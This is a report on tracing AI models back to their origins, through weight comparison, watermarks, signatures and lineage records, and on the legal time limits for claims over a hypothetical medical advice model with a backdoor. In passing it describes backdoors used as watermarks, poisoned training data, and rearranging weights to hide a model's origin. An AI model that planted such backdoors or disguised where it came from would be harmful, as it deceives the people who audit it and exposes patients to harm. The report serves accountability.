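The tool compares two sets of weights partly by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. One compressed copy of the open-weight model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other measures, the main one being how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. It identifies a parent only if the estimated probability is at least 90%.

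Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 derived models whose makers had documented the parent. It ranked the right parent first every time and produced no false positives in 107 wrong pairings. They caution that the test was small and does not guarantee the tool is free of errors. The wrong pairings also left out close relatives of the true parent. When two versions from one family fit almost equally well, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B, the tool reports a tie. Its results are therefore good evidence of which family a model came from, but sometimes weaker evidence of which version.

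Extensive fine-tuning weakens this kind of comparison too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based measures, including the cosine measure, dropped clearly for some models fine-tuned from Llama 2. Structural changes can defeat the comparison altogether. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had increased its layers from 32 to 48. Someone trying to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing how it behaves, and the tool has only a partial defence against that.

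Merging combines the weights of several models into one, but it can still be possible to estimate how much each parent contributed. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average. If *y* stands for the sampled weights of the merged model and *x₁*, *x₂* and so on for those of its parents, then *y* ≈ *α₁x₁* + *α₂x₂* + …, where the shares *α* add up to 1. Fitting this equation directly gives unreliable shares because the parents usually descend from one base model and are nearly identical. Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the base model's weights from those of the merged model and each parent, then fit the differences, which separates the parents much better.

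In a test on Monarch-7B, whose maker had published a merge recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, the fit estimated the parents' shares at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the tool did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were too alike and the merging method had added a lot of noise. The result also depends on which candidate parents the investigator includes. In another case, the true parent was left off the list, and the fit assigned 44% to a grandparent.

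### Marks that a provider plants before release

A provider can make later tracing easier by planting a mark in the model. *FLIPS* (2026) classes planted marks as watermarks and reserves "fingerprint" for traits that a model has anyway, though many researchers call both fingerprints. One very simple mark is to train the model to give its name and version when asked what it is (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025). Developers can also embed a pattern in the weights. Many planted marks work like a harmless backdoor, in which a secret prompt produces a set reply, and the provider can later try the prompt on a suspect model.

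Whether the mark survives depends on its design, and published test results sometimes conflict. In *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning completely erased an older mark called Chain&Hash and made a version of another, called instructional fingerprinting, unreliable. Merging quickly erased both. But *DNF* (2026) reports that instructional fingerprinting still worked every time after two more rounds of fine-tuning and withstood merging fairly well. The two papers used different models and training data, so a provider can't assume that a mark that survived one test will survive customers' changes to the model.

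Newer designs do better, though mostly in tests by their own inventors. *KinGuard*'s mark worked nearly 100% of the time after merging. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) also resisted merging but faded as fine-tuning continued. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that nearly all marked models with 3 or 7 billion weights kept their marks after three passes through new training data, which for some models was medical conversations. A clinic that updated its model every year until 2041 would expose the mark to far more training than that. If the secret prompt still works, that is strong evidence of descent, but its failure may only mean that the mark has worn away.

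### Why distillation is harder to trace

A distilled model receives none of its teacher's weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to every method that compares weights. Comparing outputs might still reveal a resemblance, but Nikolić and colleagues measured the accuracy of this method on the ordinary customised models they collected, so their figures don't show how often it would identify a distilled model's teacher.

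According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods for detecting distillation often require the provider to have watermarked the teacher model in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mark designed for detecting distillation. As the teacher generates an answer, the provider uses a stand-in model to work out which word choices would leave the clearest trace in a student model trained on the text, and favours those words. The provider can later test a suspect model for the trace.

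The method gave stronger detection than earlier watermarks for the same loss of quality, even when the researchers did not know the student model's structure. They tested it on mathematics problems, conversation and computer code. A medical provider might reasonably hesitate to let a watermark influence the wording of dosing advice.

### Signatures, bills of materials and lineage fields

Statistical tests would matter less if every model came with a reliable record of its origin, and model signing provides part of that record. A publisher computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. *Sentry* (2025) explains how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, also checks the signer's identity and logs the signature so that it can be verified later. If someone finds an old disk in 2041, a matching signature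 can show that its files are exactly the ones the publisher released. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that the chip company NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, but users have to set up the check themselves when they download one.

A signature identifies a file but does not show what anyone made from it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every round of fine-tuning or compression requires new hashes and a new signature. People who run models on their own computers often use a quantized copy, which is compressed by storing each weight with less precision. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. None included enough information for an outsider to confirm a file's origin by rebuilding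 it exactly from the original model.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories, but could not reproduce any of the most common type from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing details (a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe), they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. The approach worked for recent releases of the compression software but failed for an older one. Recording these details at the time would take a publisher almost no effort. If nobody recorded them, comparing weights can still link a compressed copy to its original, though not with certainty.

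A bill of materials for an AI system is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its training data and licences. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Every list had the basic fields, such as a name and version, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description. Some fields, including information about training, were empty in every list, which may partly reflect what the software could extract.

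Uploaders to Hugging Face can also name the base model in an optional field. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found usable information about a model's family in about a quarter of all repositories in March 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a similar figure for a smaller collection. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted how many models had a model card, the page describing the model.

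| Record | Models counted | Share that had it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable base-model information | 2,751,212 | 25.8% | Lan and colleagues |
| Base-model tag | 1,922,385 | 29.6% | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* |
| Training datasets | 1,922,385 | 7.1% | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* |
| Training datasets, models with over 100 downloads | 97,940 | 39.35% | Erfan and colleagues |
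| Model card | About 1.9 million | 67.0% | *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* |

Popular models have better records, but Lan and colleagues found that more than half of the top fifth by downloads still lacked base-model information. They add that uploaders often copy these fields from other models or change them in ways that hide the true parent, so a completed field is only the uploader's claim. The text of a model card can sometimes fill the gap. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple search of the cards found the correct parent for 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. These figures all concern public repositories, which would probably not include a model that a clinic built for its own use.

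### What is still possible after the parent's weights are deleted

Deletion does not make all of these methods useless, but each then depends on something that somebody saved earlier.

| Method | What must have survived | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The parent's answers to the test prompts | Whether the suspect resembles the parent more than it resembles the controls |
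| Comparing weights | A fingerprint of the parent | Whether the suspect probably inherited the parent's weights |
| Mark planted in the model | The secret prompt and its expected reply, or the key to a pattern in the weights | Whether the suspect still has the provider's mark |
| Mark placed in the outputs | The provider's detection key | Whether the suspect probably trained on marked outputs |
| Signature | The signed list of hashes | Whether a newly found copy is the released file |
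| Bill of materials or lineage field | The document itself | What the model's maker declared about its origin |

Nikolić and colleagues note that a tester can collect the answers of the parent and the controls once and reuse them for every suspect. Ordinary customer logs would be a poor substitute for these answers, because the test relies on prompts chosen to distinguish one model from another. Some other methods cannot use saved answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that "targeted" output tests design their prompts around one source model and typically need that model's weights to do so.

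If nothing of the parent survives, an investigator can still compare the suspect model with the parent's surviving relatives. When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent from their list, the top candidate was another model from the same developer in all five cases. Such a match could point to a provider, but an investigator could easily name the wrong version if the right one is no longer available to test.

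### Tracing the clinic's model

In the invented case, suppose that the provider has deleted the medical advice system, while the clinic still runs the model it distilled from that system in 2029. The patient with organ damage took the drug for years, and some of the dosing advice may have come from each system. An investigator in 2041 would go through these steps:

1. **Separate the two systems.** The clinic's request logs are long gone, but its code history shows that it used the provider's system until the end of 2029 and its own model afterwards. The dates in the patient's file then show which system probably gave each piece of advice.
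2. **Identify the provider's version.** If the old code contains a fixed identifier, this step is complete. If it contains an alias, the investigator needs the provider's record of which version the alias pointed to on each date.
3. **Find the model that the clinic started from.** The clinic still has its own weights, so the investigator can compare them with open-weight models from the time. Suppose they match one that people can still download.
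4. **Show that the clinic's model learned from the provider's system.** **The trail fails here** unless somebody kept the right evidence. The match in the previous step identifies the starting model, not the teacher. The provider's weights are gone, nobody saved its answers to a set of test prompts, and it never marked its outputs.

The clinic's training data could link its model to the provider's. Distillation trains a model on a teacher model's outputs, so a dated copy of those outputs would contain the provider's model's answers, possibly including the wrong doses. This would be more direct evidence than any statistical comparison, provided the clinic could show where the data came from.

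The backdoor raises another difficulty, because hidden traits seldom pass between models with different starting points. The investigator knows the starting point of the clinic's model from the weight comparison, but needs the provider's technical documents or a saved fingerprint of its system to learn whether the provider's model had the same one.

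## Working out whether a claim is still in time

Identifying the model version also gives the investigator a release date, and the outer limit on claims usually runs from it. Four questions then settle whether a claim is in time:

1. Which country's law applies? Within the EU, a regulation known as Rome II usually selects the law of the country where the injured person lived when the damage occurred, provided the product was on sale there. The same law sets the time limits.
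2. What kind of damage is it? An injury, a wrecked machine and lost income may fall under different laws, each with its own limits.
3. When did each period start? For a limitation period, this usually depends on what the claimant knew. For an expiry period, it depends on when the product went on sale.
4. Has anything suspended or stopped the clock, such as the claimant's childhood or a lawsuit?

A claim has to meet both limits, so a patient who sues promptly on learning the truth can still be too late.

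### The two limits in the new EU directive

The European Union's new directive on defective products applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A product reaches that market when it is first supplied commercially within the EU, whether or not customers pay, so an earlier launch in the United States does not count. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, which could exclude an open-weight model released by a group of volunteers.

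Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used professionally. Compensation covers the financial losses that follow from such damage, so an injured patient can recover lost wages, but a company cannot recover lost income.

The limitation period is three years. It starts when the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect, and the identity of a company that can be held liable. A patient who learns that a drug has damaged her kidneys knows only about the damage. If she later finds out that faulty software set the dose, she also knows about the defect, but she may still need the tracing work described in the previous section to learn who made the software. Because the test includes what a person reasonably should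 know, a court can start the period earlier for someone who ignored obvious leads.

The expiry period is ten years from the product's arrival on the EU market. It rises to 25 years if the claimant could not sue within ten "due to the latency of a personal injury". The longer period therefore does not apply to damaged property or lost data, however late somebody discovers the loss. Latency must also be the reason for the delay, so a court might well refuse the extension to someone whose symptoms appeared in the eighth year, because that person could have sued in time. Tulibacka (2025) points out in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future* that the directive does not define latency. National courts will therefore have to decide what counts.

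National law decides what suspends the three-year period. In Ireland, for example, applying to the state's Injuries Resolution Board suspends it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *When does the Clock Start?* The directive has no similar provision for the expiry period. The injured person has to start proceedings against a company that can be held liable before that period ends.

A claimant who sues the wrong company can run out of time to sue the right one. In a 2009 case about a vaccine, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a claimant who had mistakenly sued the supplier could replace it with the producer only within the ten years, unless the producer wholly owned the supplier (EUbusiness' *New circumstances bypass 10 year substitution period for incorrect proceedings* (2009)). The new directive requires proceedings against "an economic operator" that can be liable, where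 the old one referred to the producer. Suing one liable company may therefore now preserve the claim against the others, but a cautious lawyer would sue all of them within the ten years.

### Which release starts the clock

The date of sale is easy to establish for a car or a heater. The starting date is harder to find when a provider changes its model every few months, and the directive does not state whether each version is a separate product.

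Suppose a provider launches a service in the EU in 2027 and replaces the model behind it in 2031, keeping the same product name. Claims over the new version's advice expire in 2041 if that version is a separate product, but in 2037, six years after its release, if it is an update to the original.

The directive partly deals with this by giving a substantially modified product a new ten-year period, which starts when the modified product goes on sale or into use. EU or national safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they do not, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Retraining a general assistant to recommend drug doses could easily meet both conditions, while a security patch would normally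 meet neither.

Changes by either the provider or a deployer can restart the period. An outsider who makes a substantial modification may also become liable as a manufacturer. The directive does not make clear whether a deployer's modification also restarts the period for claims against the original provider, which may have had nothing to do with the change.

A new period does not help someone injured by the unmodified product. The time limit for that claim still runs from the original release, which is another reason to establish exactly which version gave the advice.

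### Products sold before 9 December 2026

The old 1985 directive still covers products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. It has the same three-year limitation period and a ten-year expiry period, but no extension for latent injury.

As first published, the new directive covered products marketed after 9 December, while the old one covered products marketed before that date, so neither applied to a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by changing the new directive's date to 8 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

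A one-day difference in when a model goes on sale can now change the deadline for a claim by fifteen years. If a medical model goes on sale on 8 December 2026 and slowly damages a patient's liver, the patient's right to compensation under the directive ends in December 2036. If it goes on sale the next day, the right can last until December 2051.

Every AI model already on the EU market falls under the old directive, which is less generous to claimants. For example, any claim under that directive over the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 will expire in September 2035 if the model reached the EU on its release date. The claimant would first have to show that software is a product, because the old directive does not mention software.

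A directive also needs national legislation to take effect, as LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) notes. With less than four months to go before the deadline of 9 December 2026, Reed Smith sorted the 27 member states by progress:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
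| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since moved to the first group. Its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 9 December and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems for the first time.

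Claimants have a problem if their government is late in implementing the directive, because an individual normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out may have a claim against the state, but both routes are slower and less certain than suing the provider under a law that implements the directive. This matters more for models that reach the market in the next few months than for a system that goes on sale in 2028, when most of this should be settled.

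### LF v Sanofi Pasteur

The old ten-year limit was nearly struck down in 2026, in a case about a slow-developing illness. A French employee, called LF in the court papers, received a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio on 20 March 2003. She developed persistent ailments from 2004, and doctors attributed them to an ingredient of the vaccine after a muscle biopsy in 2008. A 2016 expert report found that her condition had stabilised but that nobody could conclude that the vaccine had caused it, according to *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. She sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in June 2020, at least seven years after the ten-year limit had passed.

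Lower French courts dismissed the case as too late. In July 2023, France's highest civil court set that decision aside, ruling that the three-year period for a progressive illness could not start until the illness had stabilised. The appeal court in Rouen then asked the Court of Justice for guidance on EU law.

Advocate General Laila Medina gave her opinion before the court ruled. Advocates general are independent advisers whose proposals the judges often adopt but do not have to follow. The judges disagreed with her on two of the three questions. In the table below, her answers come from the press release, and the court's come from the summary in Dilworth (2026), *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*.

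| Question | Advocate General, June 2025 | Court, 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can LF also sue the maker for fault? | Yes, if the claim is not confined to the defect | Yes, if the claim has a basis other than the defect |
| Is the ten-year limit valid for progressive illness? | Not if the illness had not stabilised within the ten years | Yes |
| When do the three years start? | When the illness stabilises | When the claimant knows, or should know, of the damage, defect and producer, even if the illness is still changing |

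Medina argued that people with a progressive disease cannot judge the size of their loss until the disease stops evolving. Starting the time limit earlier, she said, would deter them from suing or force them to claim piece by piece. She also argued that a limit that took away their rights before that point would breach the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The judges thought that LF and others like her had a remedy, because they could have stopped time running by suing within ten years. The law firm Linklaters, which welcomed the ruling from the manufacturers' side, reports that the judges mentioned one way to do this, a declaratory action, in which a court can rule on who is liable before anyone knows how bad the injury will become. The judges also thought that strict liability, which does not depend on fault, puts a heavy burden on manufacturers and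 needs a limit to avoid holding back new technology. They objected to stabilisation as a starting point because it is vague and, in a progressive illness, might come only when the patient dies.

This reasoning suits LF, who was diagnosed five years after the injection, but not someone who feels well for ten years and so has no grounds for a declaratory action. The court still found nothing that affected the validity of the limit, and it made no exception for such people. A court will probably apply the ten-year limit as written to anyone with a hidden injury from a model now on sale. The ruling also removes any reason to wait for a final prognosis. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* (2026), the three-year period can run before the claimant knows the full extent of the harm.

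### Claims based on fault

LF's other route, a claim for fault, may matter more for late AI claims. It falls under national law, so the directive's time limits do not apply. The claimant has to prove that the company behaved wrongly, for instance by keeping a product on sale after learning that it was unsafe. Proof of a defect alone is not enough. The new directive also preserves such claims, and Dilworth expects the court to give the same answer under it.

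National limits for these claims can be much longer. In France, a person with a bodily injury generally has ten years to sue from the date the injury stabilises. Germany generally allows three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learns the relevant facts, but for bodily injuries the outer limit is thirty years from the wrongful act.

Tulibacka, writing before the ruling, doubted that courts could keep the two kinds of claim apart, because a company is at fault for failing to monitor its product only if there was something unsafe to notice, and EU law defines a defect as a lack of safety. The court has now accepted the distinction, but defendants will raise the same objection. A claimant will have a stronger case with evidence of a separate decision, such as a provider's decision to leave a system unchanged until December after receiving reports of wrong doses in March.

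### The United Kingdom

The UK adopted the 1985 directive's limits while it was an EU member and still has them. A claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 expires ten years after the producer supplied the product, with no extension for latent injury. English courts do not have to follow LF v Sanofi Pasteur, but Dilworth thinks they would almost certainly uphold the ten-year limit and probably start the three-year period at the same point.

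A negligence claim can again avoid the limit. The Limitation Act 1980 gives a person with a physical injury three years to sue from the injury or from learning of it, with no outer limit, and a judge can allow a late claim where that would be fair. A patient in Leeds whose organ damage comes to light in 2041 could therefore sue for negligence even though a claim under the 1987 Act had expired, but would have to prove carelessness.

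The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability. Dilworth wrote in March 2026 that it would hold a formal public consultation, and suggested that this could cover whether to follow the EU in allowing more time to claim for some injuries. Whatever the outcome, Northern Ireland must implement the new EU directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so the time limits in Northern Ireland and England will differ.

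### The United States

State law sets most American time limits. Many states apply a discovery rule, which starts the limitation period when the claimant discovers the injury or should have discovered it. States differ on what else the claimant must know before the period starts.

In United States v. Kubrick (1979), a case under a federal law on claims against the government, the US Supreme Court interpreted the time limit strictly. A veterans' hospital had treated William Kubrick's infected leg with an antibiotic in 1968, and he began to lose his hearing. A specialist told him in January 1969 that the drug was a likely cause. He learned only in 1971 that the hospital should not have used it, and he sued the following year. The court held that the two-year period had started in 1969, when he knew of his injury and its cause, even though he did not yet know that anyone had made a mistake.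 Under the EU directive, the period would not have started until he also knew, or should have known, of the defect.

A later case, Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery (2005), is closer to that of the patient injured because of a backdoor. Brandi Fox fell ill after stomach surgery in 1999 and sued her surgeon. In 2001 the surgeon testified that a surgical stapler might have malfunctioned, and Fox tried to add its maker to the lawsuit. The California Supreme Court held that the time for suing the maker could start when she had reason to suspect the stapler, even though she had long known that the operation had gone wrong.

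The discovery rule does not extend an expiry period, which is why the North Carolina landowners lost in the Supreme Court's CTS decision. Expiry periods for products vary by state. Indiana's is generally ten years from delivery to the first user. Texas generally allows fifteen years from the sale, with an exception for diseases whose symptoms had not appeared by then. California has no general expiry period for products. If the first American customer had bought the medical advice system on 1 September 2028, the period would end in September 2038 in Indiana and September 2043 in Texas. Legislatures wrote these laws with physical goods in mind, so courts may have to decide whether a model that runs on its provider's computers is a product that anyone "sells" or "delivers".

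Most states suspend the limitation period for children until they turn 18, but this does not necessarily suspend the expiry period. Indiana's law applies regardless of age. If the system injured a six-year-old in Indiana in 2029, the child would turn 18 in 2041, three years after the claim had expired.

A technology can also cause the same harm repeatedly. In Cothron v. White Castle System (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court heard the case of a restaurant manager whose employer had made her scan her fingerprint to use its computers. A state privacy law had required consent for such scans since 2008, and she sued in 2018. The company argued that her only claim dated from the first scan after the law took effect, which would have made it too late. The court held by four votes to three that every scan without consent created a new claim. The judges relied on the wording of that privacy law, so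 the ruling does not automatically cover a model that repeats a wrong dose every month. A patient would need to show that each dose did separate damage.

### Two American proposals

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a national right to sue over harm from AI systems. Under section 303, claimants would have four years to sue from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. That period would be suspended while a claimant is under 18, or has a mental illness or intellectual disability that prevents them from making decisions about their rights. The section sets no final deadline that applies regardless of when the harm is discovered.

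A claim under the bill would be federal, so a state's expiry period would probably not block it. The law in the CTS case, by contrast, only adjusted the time limits for claims under state law. The bill would leave state claims in place, and the state limits would presumably still apply to them.

A second proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, and would allow six years to sue.

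The ARCH Act's six-year period could end before the AI LEAD Act's four-year period, because the six years would start when somebody discovers the injury, and the ARCH Act does not mention the cause. Someone who was hurt in 2029 and learned in 2041 that a backdoor was responsible would have until 2045 under the AI LEAD Act. Under the ARCH Act's wording, the time would have run out in 2035, unless a court read "injury" to include its cause.

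Few individual victims could use the ARCH Act because it covers only catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries to 500 people. Harm can be added up over twelve months, so many separate wrong doses could reach that threshold, but somebody would first have to connect the cases.

The ARCH Act also has a special rule for open-weight models, under which a developer who releases the weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The five-year limit applies to when the harm happens, not to when the victims sue. If somebody triggered a backdoor in the sixth year, the resulting harm would be outside this rule, although copies of an open-weight model can remain in use indefinitely. The bill's general liability rule has no such cut-off, so a court might have to decide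 whether the general rule still applied.

| Rules | Time to sue | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU, products marketed from 9 December 2026 | 3 years from knowledge of damage, defect and liable company | 10 years from marketing, or 25 for latent injury |
| EU, earlier products | 3 years from knowledge of damage, defect and producer | 10 years from marketing |
| AI LEAD Act (proposal) | 4 years from discovery of harm and cause | None in the section on time limits |
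| ARCH Act (proposal) | 6 years from discovery of injury | None in general, but harm from open weights must occur within 5 years of release |

### The three losses in the invented case

The medical advice system went on the EU market on 1 September 2028, so the new directive applies. We assume that the provider never substantially modified it.

The first patient's organ damage developed without symptoms and came to light in 2041. The ten-year period ended in September 2038, but the patient could not have sued by then because the injury was latent. The 25-year period therefore applies, and the right to compensation lasts until September 2053. However, the patient also has to sue within the three-year limitation period, which ends in June 2044 if the damage, the defect and the provider's identity are all clear by June 2041. It would end later if the patient made reasonable efforts but needed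 longer to identify the provider.

Some of this patient's doses came from the clinic's own model, so the patient has a second possible claim with its own time limits. Distilling the clinic's model from the provider's system did not alter that system, so the clinic's model is better described as a new product than as a modified one. The clinic started using it in January 2030, which would put the outer limit for latent injury in January 2055.

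The second patient has a much weaker claim, because the injury was obvious in 2029 and only its cause was hidden. The 25-year period depends on the injury being latent, so the claim arguably expired in September 2038, three years before anybody found the backdoor.

The 25-year period probably does not cover an injury that looks like an ordinary medical mistake. The directive does not define latency, so a lawyer could argue that such an injury is latent because its cause is hidden. But the directive lists knowledge of the damage and knowledge of the defect separately for the three-year period, and mentions only the injury for the 25-year period, which suggests a deliberate choice. The European Parliament's summary also refers to symptoms that are slow to emerge, not causes that are slow to come to light. The patient has a better chance with a claim for fault. In Germany, a patient who learned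 of the backdoor in 2041 could sue until the end of 2044, but would have to show that the provider had been careless about its training data.

The clinic cannot use the directive because it is a business, not an individual, and because the directive does not cover lost income that does not result from injury or property damage. It would have to rely on its contract with the provider or on other national law, whose time limits may be shorter. The AI LEAD Act would count financial injury as harm, and its definition of a claimant includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general and individuals, so it is unclear whether the clinic could sue under the Act.

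### Whether there should be an outer limit

One practical argument for an outer limit is that an insurer covering a medical model has to estimate how many claims will arrive and when. A fixed end date makes that possible and lets the provider stop planning for claims over old products. Without one, cover might become expensive or unavailable, which would also hurt claimants, because an insurer may be the only party left with any money. Manufacturers also argue that late claims can be unfair, because safety standards rise over time and a court in 2050 may find it hard to judge a product from 2028 by what people could reasonably expect when it was new.

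Evidence also gets worse with age, as witnesses die and companies throw records away. This is a sound argument for time limits on claims about most products, but a weaker one for software, because an intact copy of a model's weights does not deteriorate as a machine or a memory does. If the provider has kept a working copy with its settings and logs, an investigator can test the model decades later almost as well as on the day of its release. If the provider has deleted everything, the evidence is gone long before any ten-year limit. How well the evidence survives therefore depends largely on the provider, so its loss is an awkward reason for a rule that protects the provider.

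One objection to outer limits is that they can end a claim before the victim could have brought it. The European Court of Human Rights considered such a case in Howald Moor v. Switzerland (2014). Hans Moor, a Swiss mechanic, worked with asbestos until the 1970s and was diagnosed with cancer in 2004. Swiss law counted ten years from the exposure, so the claim had expired long before he fell ill. The court held that applying the limit in these circumstances breached the right of access to a court. Tulibacka sees the EU's 25-year extension as a response to this problem, but warns that some diseases take even longer to appear. She would still keep an outer limit, which she regards as an essential part of the balance between consumers and industry.

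The distinction between the two patients is harder to defend. Neither could have sued by 2038, and neither was to blame, yet one has another fifteen years to sue and the other has no time left. The best argument for treating them differently is that doctors can usually establish whether a disease was slow to emerge, whereas almost anyone with an old injury could allege a hidden cause. If hidden causes were exempt, the limit might rarely apply. A narrow exception could address this, for example by requiring the claimant to prove that the defect was undetectable in ordinary use. That would cover a backdoor but not an ordinary wrong answer that nobody had checked.

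Tulibacka suggests another compromise for progressive illnesses, in which an injured person could protect a claim by notifying the company while the injury was still developing. The company would know that a claim might come, and the person would not have to sue before the extent of the harm was clear. For AI models, the provider would also learn from the notice which version's records to keep. This would not help the second patient, who did not know in 2029 that there was anyone to notify.

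## Finding a party that can be made to pay

A claim made within the time limit is worth nothing if everyone liable has gone out of business. By 2041, the provider of a model from 2028 may be insolvent or dissolved, or a competitor may have bought what was left of it. An investigator therefore needs to list everyone the law holds liable, then find out which of them can still pay, directly or through an insurer.

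### Who is liable under the EU directive

Article 8 of the European Union's directive sets out whom an injured person can sue.

| Possible defendant | Condition for liability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective | The provider of a medical advice system |
| Maker of a component | Its defective component made the whole product defective, and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to it | The company whose general-purpose model the system runs on |
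| Company that substantially modifies the product | It acts outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies the product or puts it into use | A hospital group that retrains a general assistant to recommend doses |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | The Irish subsidiary that sells an American provider's system |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative inside it | A warehouse that packs and ships devices |
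| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | A reseller of the system |

"Manufacturer" covers more than the company that trained the model. It includes a business that puts its name or trademark on somebody else's product, so a hospital chain that sells a rebranded advice system is liable as if it had built the system. It also includes a business that develops a product for its own use, like the clinic in the invented case.

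The maker of a component will often be the defendant with the most money, because many small companies build their products on a large developer's model. A hosted model probably counts as a component, since the directive's definition includes digital services that a product needs in order to work. The developer can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions its manufacturer gave.

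The entries for foreign products are less useful for software than for goods. A fulfilment service provider handles warehousing, packing, addressing or dispatch, and a model reached over the internet needs none of these. The authorised representative is a better prospect, because the AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint one for high-risk systems. But the directive does not require a representative to have a minimum amount of money or insurance, so it could be a small office with a few staff.

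A distributor can avoid liability just by naming a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier. It does not have to guarantee that the company can pay, so naming one that has since failed is probably still enough.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them. Suppose a patient has lost €300,000, and both the provider and the maker of the underlying model are liable. If the provider is bankrupt, the model maker owes the full €300,000 and is left with a worthless claim against the provider. An outsider's wrongdoing also does not reduce the amount. If an attacker had poisoned the provider's training data, the provider could not deduct the attacker's share.

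The directive also allows a claim by someone who has taken over the injured person's rights, such as a health insurer that paid for the treatment. Insurers see many patients' bills and have a financial reason to look for a common cause, so they may be better placed than any individual to pursue a claim for harm that emerges slowly.

Under the directive, a business that only uses a product is not liable for the product's defects. This includes a clinic that runs the provider's system unchanged, although a patient can still sue the clinic for medical negligence. That claim would depend on whether the doctor should have noticed that the dose was wrong.

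### Models that nobody sells

The directive excludes non-commercial open-source software, so some model makers cannot be held liable under it. The exclusion probably covers a university group that publishes a model for other researchers, but probably not a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

Whether the exclusion applies may also depend on the model's licence. The directive's preamble describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, licences for popular open-weight models often restrict how people may use them or limit the number of monthly users. A model with such restrictions may fall outside the exclusion even if a non-profit released it.

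The exclusion does not protect a company that builds a volunteer's model into a commercial product. According to the preamble, the company is liable for defects in the free component, but the volunteer is not. A patient injured by such a product therefore has one fewer defendant, and if the company becomes insolvent, there may be no solvent component maker to claim against.

### When the liable company is insolvent

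Article 8(5) of the directive deals with victims who get nothing because the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist. It allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, but does not require them to do either.

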